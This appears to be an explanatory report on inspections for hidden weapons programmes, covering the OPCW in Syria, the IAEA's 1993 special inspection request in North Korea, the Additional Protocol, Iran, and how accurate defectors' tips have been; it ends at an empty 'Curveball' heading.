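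In Syria, governments and the OPCW used several substitutes for a challenge inspection. From 2014 a Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syrian officials about gaps in their declaration. By November 2020 more than 20 meetings had failed to settle all the questions, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). The OPCW's May 2026 report lists 26 issues raised since 2014, of which only seven have been resolved. The team's main weakness was that it depended on the state it was checking. One inspector told the BBC that everything his colleagues knew of had been removed or destroyed, but they knew only what Syria had told them.

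The OPCW also created a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether attackers had used toxic chemicals. The treaty has its own procedure for investigating alleged use, but the state that was attacked normally invokes it. Syria was unlikely to request an investigation of itself, and Greengarden thinks the OPCW set up the mission to get around this. The mission went to places where people had been poisoned, not to places where the poison might have been made or stored. When it investigated the Douma attack, danger kept its team out of the town for almost a week after the team reached Syria. In March 2019 the mission concluded that the attack had involved a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. It had no authority to say who was responsible.

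Other bodies took on the task of identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. From 2015, the UN and the OPCW ran a Joint Investigative Mechanism, which found the Syrian government responsible for attacks. Russia then vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate. In June 2018, the OPCW's members created an Investigation and Identification Team, which did not need the Security Council's approval. The team can reach firm conclusions, but slowly. In January 2026, it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

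In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve every open question. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. By then they had used nearly every measure available to them except the challenge inspection.

One reason may be that a challenge inspection seemed redundant in Syria. Resolution 2118 already required Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site, and the council had ordered the inspections at Barzah without any single government having to request them. On paper, these powers went as far as a challenge inspection or further, but they lacked its short timetable, its observer from the requesting state and its controls on vehicles leaving the site. They also depended on cooperation from Assad's government, as a challenge inspection would have. Bertha is concerned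 that states kept creating new bodies for Syria while leaving the treaty's own instruments for suspected violations unused.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities under President Ahmed al-Sharaa invited the OPCW back. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have played a part in the chemical weapons programme. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reported the same figure in 2025, along with evidence of nerve agents in samples from one site.

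By late May 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. Samples from decayed, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The inspectors judged that Syria might have been required to declare at least four of the locations.

That month, a team made the main discovery at undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and says the team also found ingredients for sarin and stocks of hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had already used to link Assad's forces to earlier attacks.

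Some of the weapons matched the ones used in those attacks. A UN official told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013 (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Sampson (2026) reported in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* that the bombs were of the kind that fell on Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia's delegate told the Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that its findings needed careful checking.

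The physical evidence has since become harder to dispute. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), the first such destruction since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria destroyed a first chemical missile in November, according to Shatta's report for the Syrian state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). Members had restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

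Former insiders helped bring this about, though it is hard to say how much. The OPCW has held several rounds of interviews with people who once worked on Syria's chemical weapons. In March 2026 it reported that these interviews further supported its conclusion that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme. The interviews, along with samples and documents, also helped it identify the four sites that Syria may have had to declare, but the OPCW does not say how much each source contributed. Syria's representative told the Security Council that Syrian experts had played a leading role in the May discovery. His government has an interest in taking the credit, but it also controls the sites and knows the people involved.

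The documents are another form of inside information, and Syria had handed over about 100,000 of them by October 2026, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Many of the people who could explain them may have reason to fear prosecution. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported that in September the government was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme. Trials may bring justice for the victims, but they could also deter other former employees from talking.

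These interviews differ from the tips that might start a challenge inspection because the former employees spoke after the government they had served was gone, and with its successor's support. Under Assad, they could have been killed for giving the same information. The Syrian findings show that insiders can know a great deal that a declaration leaves out, but they are little evidence of how many would have spoken while it was dangerous.

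### Whether a challenge inspection would have found the weapons earlier

A challenge inspection would have needed a specific location, and it is unclear whether any government knew the right ones. American officials said after the 2018 strikes that a "large quantity" of Syria's chemical weapons was stored elsewhere, and that some of it might be in schools and apartment buildings. They evidently had some intelligence about other sites, but they may not have known which buildings to search.

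The recent work has also been discouragingly slow. The inspectors had a cooperative government, former weapons experts to question and boxes of official papers, but they still needed about 14 months from their first visits to find the munitions. They lost part of that time to a security crisis that forced them to leave the country in March 2026. A challenge inspection would have given them 84 hours at a single site, hosted by a hostile government. By May 2026, the OPCW had identified only about one in five of even the sites it chose to visit first as possibly declarable, though that share may rise as it analyses more samples and documents.

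Evidence can disappear even when a government is trying to help inspectors. Under Syria's post-Assad government, 75 undeclared cylinders went missing in the Aleppo area after the OPCW had learned of them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Assad's officials, who had no wish to help, could surely have moved some cylinders in five days.

A request for Barzah in April 2018, which Greengarden recommends, would therefore probably not have uncovered the stores that inspectors found in 2026, though it might have produced better evidence about Barzah itself. The case for a request would have been much stronger if a former employee had named a bunker and described its contents, because inspectors could then have used their 84 hours on the right building. Buried barrels and contaminated equipment would have been hard to remove in time. If Assad had refused entry, governments could have pointed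 to a clear violation years before his fall.

OPCW staff knew the gaps in Syria's declaration better than almost anyone and reported them to member states every month for more than a decade, but no member responded by requesting a challenge inspection.

### Whether an unused right can still deter

The lack of requests does not prove that the challenge inspection has failed, since it could also mean that the threat of inspection deters nearly all members from cheating. A government may have considered building a secret plant and dropped the idea because inspectors could arrive with a few days' notice, and nobody outside that government would know. Most of the treaty's 193 members have also never faced a serious public accusation, so few requests would be expected.

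The right of any member to request a challenge inspection clearly did not deter Assad, who kept hidden weapons in Syria for eleven years. But his government also used chemical weapons repeatedly in front of witnesses with cameras. A ruler who accepts that much exposure is unlikely to worry about inspectors finding a warehouse, so his conduct is poor evidence of how a more cautious government would weigh the risk.

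The stronger objection is that the right to request an inspection deters cheating only if states believe someone will use it, and each year without a request makes that harder to believe. Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged it would become and the more proof a requesting state would need. Bertha adds that the first inspection will attract enormous attention, so an inconclusive result would do more damage than if challenge inspections were common.

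States don't request challenge inspections partly because no state has ever requested one. In 1998 a government could have presented a request as a routine use of a new treaty. A request now would be unprecedented, so the government making it would need more confidence in its informant than the treaty requires.

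## What happened when the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993?

The IAEA appears to have demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state only once, in North Korea in February 1993. Its evidence came from laboratory samples and satellite pictures, not from an insider's tip. Despite this strong physical evidence, North Korea refused, gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and never let inspectors examine the two sites they had asked to see.

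### When the agency may ask

Article 73(b) of North Korea's safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), follows the agency's model text. It lets the agency make a special inspection if it considers the state's information, including explanations and the results of routine inspections, "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The agency does not have to prove or even allege a violation. Lost records, an honest accounting error or a hidden plant could each justify a request if the agency needs to know more to do its job.

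Article 77 still requires the agency to consult the state and agree with it on any extra access, but the Board of Governors can act before a dispute is settled. Under Article 18, it can declare an action "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it without delay. A British minister confirmed in Hansard (1992) that there is no fixed notice period. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

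Until 1992 the agency had never used its power to make special inspections at an undeclared site. Iraq's secret weapons programme changed governments' minds about doing so. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), the Board reaffirmed in February 1992 that the agency could make special inspections and obtain additional information and access to additional locations, though it expected to need such inspections only on "rare occasions". The IAEA record of that year's General Conference shows that one speaker understood the Board to have confirmed the agency's authority wherever there were signs of undeclared material or activities.

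The British prime minister told Parliament that the agency could use its right to special inspections only if it had information pointing to undeclared activities, and intelligence services were an obvious source (Hansard, 1991). When the Board reaffirmed that right, it did not limit additional information to what the inspected state supplied. The North Korean case soon tested whether governments would accept a request that relied partly on another country's satellite pictures.

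### Plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea (DPRK) joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months. The agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). The next month North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of all its nuclear material and installations.

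The report listed a small amount of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a chemical plant then separates it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. North Korea said it had done this only once, in 1990, with damaged rods from a small reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. The plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, was 180 metres long and six storeys high. The declared yield was far too little for a bomb. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts it at about 90 grams, from roughly 70 rods containing about 130 grams in total.

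Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets for handling purified plutonium. North Korea allowed the wipes although it was not yet obliged to. The agency had just gained much better methods of analysis from its work in Iraq. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, a former agency official recalls that the North Koreans "didn't know what we could learn".

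The wipes gave the agency dates. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly purified plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. After *t* years the ratio of the two is:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2<sup>*t*/14.3</sup> − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, the ratios from all the glove boxes should have matched that year. The agency's results instead suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

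Another comparison used plutonium-240, whose share rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same proportions of each plutonium isotope, but the declared plutonium and the traces in the waste did not. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, compared them to two gloves from different pairs in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993). There should therefore have been other plutonium that matched the waste and other waste that matched the plutonium. The samples also suggested that the fuel had been in the reactor longer than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

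The agency could not tell from any of this how much was missing. Albright explains that inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would add a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken many more rods from the newer reactor, which could add several kilograms.

Albright's high estimate is based on a shutdown of that reactor in 1989, which an American official said lasted about 70 days. Albright reckoned this was long enough to unload at least half the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. The proportions in the samples implied 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, so the fuel would have held between 7 and 14 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. Albright warned that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated the stockpile.

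North Korea responded that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste and distorted the proportions, and that the agency had not allowed for uneven conditions inside the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for some of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea supplied few of the operating records that could have settled the matter.

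### Pictures of a buried waste site

The best way to look for missing plutonium was to look for the waste from producing it. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Seven kilograms would therefore leave about 1,400 cubic metres, more than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

American satellite pictures suggested two sites to inspect, both at Yongbyon. One was an outdoor site with round and square holes in concrete, arranged in a pattern that Soviet-designed research centres used for liquid and solid waste. It looked much like a waste site near Baghdad that the agency already knew. Later pictures showed the site covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs, and the road to it had disappeared. North Korea had declared a different waste site nearby, which was new and hardly used.

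The other was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys and a pair of trenches running from the laboratory, possibly for pipes. Later pictures showed earth piled around the lower storey, turning it into a basement. When two agency officials visited the building in September 1992, they saw a single storey with military equipment inside. They had no instruments for finding a basement, and the agency received the pictures that revealed it only after the visit.

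The same officials had also visited another suspected waste site that month. They concluded that it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency lost interest in it. This false alarm did no harm, because the visit was informal and the officials had accused no one.

Samples that the agency's inspectors had taken themselves showed that North Korea's information was inadequate, which is all that Article 73(b) requires for a special inspection. The pictures showed where to look for an explanation. An insider could have done that better, for example by saying what was in the basement, but the agency did not need one to have legal grounds for the inspection.

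### From a friendly visit to a formal demand

Blix tried to avoid a special inspection. North Korea had invited agency officials to visit any site, declared or not. When Blix met the country's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, in Vienna at the end of November 1992, he therefore asked for another informal visit, this time with sampling. Choi replied that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit, but he did not refuse. The cables that followed brought no agreement.

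On 9 January 1993 Blix signalled that the agency might need information under the special inspection articles. Senior officials flew to Pyongyang on 20 January and explained that, without access, they could not rule out undeclared plutonium, whether grams or kilograms. An inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in talks without getting satisfactory explanations or seeing the sites. On 9 February, ten weeks after the meeting in Vienna, Blix formally requested access to both sites and to further records.

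The Board took up the matter on 22 February. In a closed session, agency staff went through the discrepancies and showed the governors the pictures of the waste site before and after it was buried. The former official in PNNL's interviews says the Board had never had such a presentation about a member state. On 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent" without a vote and told Blix to report back within a month.

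North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors because the country was in a "state of semi-war". The United States and South Korea had resumed a large joint military exercise, Team Spirit. Two days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, so Blix answered that the safeguards agreement still applied, and the Board repeated its demand on 18 March. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

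The Security Council responded to the report on 11 May with Resolution 825, which passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, but it still refused the special inspection.

### North Korea's case against the request

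North Korea mainly argued that the two sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, so the agency had no grounds to inspect them. In its withdrawal statement, it warned that the United States would demand "one military site today and another tomorrow". North Korea also complained that the agency had relied on fabricated intelligence from a hostile power, and that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage.

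North Korea's foreign ministry later added a legal argument in a memorandum, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 20 April 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). The ministry argued that the agency had broken the safeguards agreement by inventing discrepancies and using forged intelligence, and that the law of treaties therefore entitled North Korea to suspend the agreement. It also alleged double standards, saying that inspectors had made more than 100 rounds of visits in other countries without calling for a special inspection but had demanded one in North Korea after six. North Korea had complained in earlier statements that nobody was inspecting American nuclear bases in South Korea.

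The military argument was weak, because if soldiers or their equipment could exempt a building, any state could hide a plant by moving a few trucks into it. Blix also made clear that the agency wanted only to find out what was under the floor and take samples. According to the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), the agency offered in April to discuss ways of protecting any military aspects of the two sites. North Korea did not take up the offer.

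The complaint about intelligence deserves more sympathy. North Korea's war with the United States had ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty, so it had reason to worry about what an adversary might learn from an inspection. But the agency had found the discrepancies in its own samples before the pictures made it suspicious of particular buildings. Even if every picture had been forged, the plutonium and the waste would still not have matched, and an inspection would have been a good way to expose the forgery.

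### What the request achieved

On a favourable reading, the request exposed a violation. North Korea had to explain the discrepancies or refuse in public, and its refusal breached the safeguards agreement. Fischer, whose history the agency published, credits the Board with endorsing Blix's demand within four days, and says the pictures set a useful precedent for states sharing intelligence with the agency.

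However, the Board found North Korea in breach for refusing access, and the agency still could not tell whether the country had hidden enough plutonium for a bomb or only a few grams. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, does not settle the question, because it could have used plutonium from fuel unloaded in 1994.

On an unfavourable reading, the request won no access and left the agency knowing less than before. After June 1993 North Korea claimed a "unique status", partly inside and partly outside the treaty, and allowed only enough inspection to keep the agency's cameras and seals working. By December, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the agency could no longer give meaningful assurance even about the declared facilities. When inspectors returned in March 1994, North Korea did not let them take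 wipe samples from the glove boxes again because, according to its memorandum, the agency would have used the results to allege more "inconsistencies".

The agency lost its other main source of evidence that spring. It wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the small reactor, which would have shown whether they had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea refused to let inspectors select and set aside the rods, and unloaded nearly the whole core within weeks. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but by then nobody could tell where in the reactor a rod had been, and Blix reported that the loss was irreversible.

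The Board suspended most of its technical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency in June 1994. The United States began to seek sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. A visit by former US president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant and eventually to dismantle them. In exchange it would get fuel oil and two modern reactors expected to cost about $4 billion.

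The framework put off inspection of the waste sites until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, which meant at least five years. Fischer writes that Washington had in effect decided it could live with uncertainty about past plutonium but not with further production. That was a reasonable bargain for a government trying to prevent a war, but it treated the agency's "essential and urgent" demand as one that could wait. American teams visited an underground site at Kumchang-ri, which proved a false alarm, but nobody inspected the two waste sites at Yongbyon. According to an IAEA fact sheet, 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main questions. In December 2002, as the framework collapsed, North Korea ordered the inspectors out.

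The request was only partly to blame for all of this. In its withdrawal statement, North Korea also cited the military exercise, and it had delayed safeguards for years before anyone mentioned a special inspection. If Blix had not asked, he would have had to keep quiet about a declaration that his own laboratories contradicted. He had already spent ten weeks trying a gentler approach. The request was justified, but it could succeed only if North Korea agreed or the Security Council imposed serious consequences for refusal, and neither happened.

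More evidence would probably not have persuaded North Korea to admit the inspectors. Its government already knew what was in the basement, so a defector's description would have given it no new reason to agree. The description might have helped the IAEA judge whether North Korea had grams or kilograms of plutonium, and so helped other governments decide how much pressure to apply.

### An invitation from Romania and a request never made in Syria

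The agency had carried out a special inspection in Romania only months earlier, and it went smoothly because the government had asked for it. After Romania's communist rulers fell in 1989, the new authorities discovered that scientists had secretly experimented with reprocessing under the old regime, and they requested an inspection on 29 April 1992. According to the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), inspectors confirmed that an experiment in December 1985 had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. That is roughly a thousandth of what North Korea declared.

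The Board still had to report Romania's breach to the Security Council, but it did so only for information and thanked the government for disclosing it. As in Syria after Assad, a new government with strong reasons to expose its predecessor's secrets helped the inspectors.

Syria under Assad also gave the agency an occasion to demand a special inspection from an unwilling government. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, which American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, when they found particles of man-made uranium, and then refused requests for further access. American diplomats publicly raised the possibility of a special inspection, but the agency never asked for one.

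In Syria, the IAEA reached the same legal result as in North Korea without a special inspection. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month. Requesting a special inspection might have added little, since bombs had destroyed the building and Syria had cleared the site, and another refusal would have made the agency's power to request one look even weaker. According to the former official in PNNL's interviews, states had been reluctant to use special inspections even before 1993, because everyone took them as a sign that the inspected state was under suspicion.

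### How the Additional Protocol lowered the threshold

The agency responded by making access to unfamiliar places more routine. In a report to its 1995 General Conference, the IAEA cited Iraq and North Korea among the reasons it needed better ways to find clandestine activities. This led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts an additional protocol must allow complementary access and declare much more, including uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites and some research that uses no nuclear material.

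The reason that inspectors need for a visit depends on the place:

- On a declared nuclear site, they may go to any building to check that nothing undeclared is there. They do not need to have found a discrepancy.
- At other places linked to the state's declaration, such as a factory that makes nuclear equipment, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve.
- At any other place that the agency names, they may take environmental samples to resolve a question or an inconsistency. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means.

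If there is a question or an inconsistency, the agency normally lets the state explain before visiting, but it can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state may ask for managed access.

This threshold is much lower than the one Blix had to meet, which was to conclude that the agency could not fulfil its responsibilities and then persuade the Board to call for access. Under a protocol, inspectors could have asked for samples at both Yongbyon sites because of one unexplained discrepancy, without the Board's approval. A request is also less accusatory because inspectors make such visits in many countries. A tip could plausibly raise the question that justifies a request, though the protocol gives tips no special standing.

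A state can still refuse inspectors despite the Additional Protocol. North Korea never brought such a protocol into force, and a state that has accepted one can still keep inspectors waiting at the gate.

### Iran

Iran's case shows that the lower threshold is useful but helps little once a government stops cooperating. Iran began applying an additional protocol provisionally in 2016, without ratifying it. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access to take samples at three undeclared places: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. Iran delayed access to two of them for months before letting the inspectors in. The samples contained particles of man-made uranium. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the protocol.

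In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said that Iran had never given a technically credible explanation for the particles (UN News, 2025). In his statement to the Board, he concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at all three places, and he tied them to a structured secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s (IAEA, 2025). Ordinary complementary access had produced the kind of evidence the agency had hoped to get from its special inspection in North Korea.

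The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran suspended cooperation, then let inspectors return to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November 2025, a Board resolution demanded full compliance "without qualification". Iran continued to refuse, and in September 2026 the Board voted to report the country to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

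By November 2026 the agency had still not returned to the bombed sites. At that month's Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that his critics were blaming the victim of the attacks for the resulting disruption, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Like North Korea in 1993, Iran cites a military threat as a reason to keep inspectors away, but its argument is stronger because it was actually attacked.

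The IAEA appears not to have formally requested a special inspection in Iran in 2025 or 2026. This makes sense for the main bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, because Iran had already declared them and its ordinary safeguards agreement entitles inspectors to visit. A special inspection would add little to that right, and it would still need the cooperation of the government that is keeping inspectors out.

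## How often have tips about hidden weapons work been right?

Insiders revealed two of the largest secret weapons programmes of the late twentieth century, in the Soviet Union and Iraq. A man who claimed inside knowledge also made up a story that the United States later used to justify a war. Nobody can calculate a reliable hit rate from this record, but it suggests what separates accurate reports from false ones.

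Tips also need to be distinguished from other intelligence, because someone who worked in a secret plant can explain what it is for, while analysts looking at a satellite picture of the building have to guess. Of four well-known false alarms between 1993 and 2003, only one began with a supposed insider.

### Two defectors from the Soviet germ programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. A few years later it began building Biopreparat, a network of germ-weapons laboratories disguised as a civilian organisation. Western governments grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax broke out downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

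In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to a presentation by the University of Maryland (2013). He described a huge programme that included work on genetically engineered germs. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, traces the reaction in Moscow through internal Soviet papers.

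The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. The next day the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme. In July officials met twice to prepare the foreign minister's reply to Washington, which was "We have no biological weapons." The convention gave Britain and the United States no right to inspect, so they had to negotiate access. Their experts first visited in January 1991, 15 months after Pasechnik's defection, and left more suspicious but without an admission.

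A second defector, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992 after 17 years in Biopreparat. Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work. According to Saxon's *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001), he had been the programme's second-ranking scientist, and his account confirmed Pasechnik's. Moscow acknowledged the programme only after Boris Yeltsin became Russia's president (The Times, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, 2001).

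Few tips receive this much confirmation. Two senior people told similar stories to different governments, the accused state eventually confessed, and historians can now read the papers in which its officials planned their denials. But at the time, even an excellent source could not produce proof at the sites. Unlike a source who stays in his job, Pasechnik alerted Soviet officials by leaving. They knew what he could reveal and had more than a year to prepare for visitors.

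### The engineer who explained Tarmiya

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The IAEA's first team arrived in May and found wrecked, stripped buildings at Tuwaitha, the declared nuclear centre. The team also visited Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq said it made electrical transformers. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the site had far more electrical capacity than such a factory would need, but the inspectors could not tell why.

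While that team was still at work, a man fled Iraq and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge project to enrich uranium with magnets. Davis and Kay (1992), two of the inspectors, credit him in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* with making it much easier to work out what Iraq was doing.

The machines he described, called calutrons, fire a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. Uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, is slightly lighter than the common uranium-238, so it follows a slightly tighter curve. If the curve has a radius of one metre, as in some of Iraq's prototypes, the two streams are only about 1.3 centimetres apart after half a circle. Each machine produces very little, so a weapons programme needs dozens of them, with enormous magnets and a great deal of electricity.

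American analysts had ruled the method out because it had proved slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to a 1991 press report reproduced as the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. The engineer gave them an idea they had rejected, and evidence they already had began to make sense. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya, where the main hall measured about 80 by 120 metres and drew its power from 132 one-megawatt transformers. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which were the magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the first inspectors had left.

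The second team set out to find the magnets. On 23 June it reached a military camp at Abu Gharaib and photographed crates through the fence, but Iraqi officials kept it out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry, but some of the team saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back from a water tower. Others drove around the camp and, while Iraqi security men shot at them, photographed the magnets. On 7 July, about seven weeks after the engineer's escape, Iraq declared its enrichment programme. At full capacity Tarmiya could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

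Inspectors learned from the tip what to look for, satellites helped them follow it, and the photographs forced Iraq to confess. Each of these sources would have achieved much less alone. Iraq needed only three days to clear heavy equipment from Abu Gharaib, fewer than the five that the Chemical Weapons Convention can allow.

### Hussein Kamel, who was right about the wrong thing

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the development and manufacture of Iraq's banned weapons. He defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the 2003 war. Two weeks later he spoke for about three hours with officials from the IAEA and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was responsible for eliminating Iraq's banned non-nuclear weapons. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the conversation.

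Kamel named Rashdiyah as the main centre for centrifuges, another kind of enrichment machine, although Iraq had insisted that the work took place at Tuwaitha. He said that Iraq had filled bombs and a few missile warheads with biological agents. He also said that Iraq had since destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and missiles but kept blueprints and moulds. According to him, a special guard unit was hiding two missile launchers, but he did not know where.

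Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because the officials asking the questions often supplied the details themselves. When Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM, asked whether there had been 25 biological warheads, Kamel said yes. Kamel also denied that Iraq had rushed to build a bomb in 1990 from uranium under IAEA safeguards. Hans Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that Iraqi papers showed it had, and that Kamel himself was in charge of the project. An insider who reveals state secrets accurately may still deny things to protect his own reputation.

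The documents Iraq released after Kamel fled were more useful than his interview. Iraq gave them to inspectors from his farm and blamed him for hiding them, an accusation he dismissed as a joke. They proved that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, which it had long denied. The government released them because it could no longer be sure what the inspectors would learn, so the defection produced evidence that Kamel had not brought with him. But according to Blix, neither Kamel nor the documents led anyone to a hidden weapon.

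Kamel's most important statement, that the weapons were gone, was essentially right. Blix and British officials later accepted that Iraq had destroyed most of its stocks in 1991. Ekeus told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel's claim. He had reason to doubt it, since Iraq had lied repeatedly and could not document the destruction. President George W. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited Kamel's defection in their case against Iraq in 2002 and 2003 but left out his statement that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. That statement became public only when *Newsweek* obtained the record, according to Democracy Now!. Kamel could not object because gunmen had killed him in February 1996, days after he returned to Iraq.

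### Natanz and the problem of the intermediary

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. It did not identify its sources. They may have worked at the sites, but some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information. American agencies apparently already knew about Natanz.

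The group correctly located the Natanz site but wrongly described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, outside analysts used commercial satellite pictures to identify it as an enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with working centrifuges, beside underground halls meant for tens of thousands more. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the site because no nuclear material had arrived. The visit began the long investigation that led to the Board's findings against Iran.

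The National Council of Resistance of Iran wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, so it had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and some of its later allegations did not hold up. Inspectors could still use its report on Natanz without trusting the group, because the report named a place that anyone with a satellite image could check.

### Curveball

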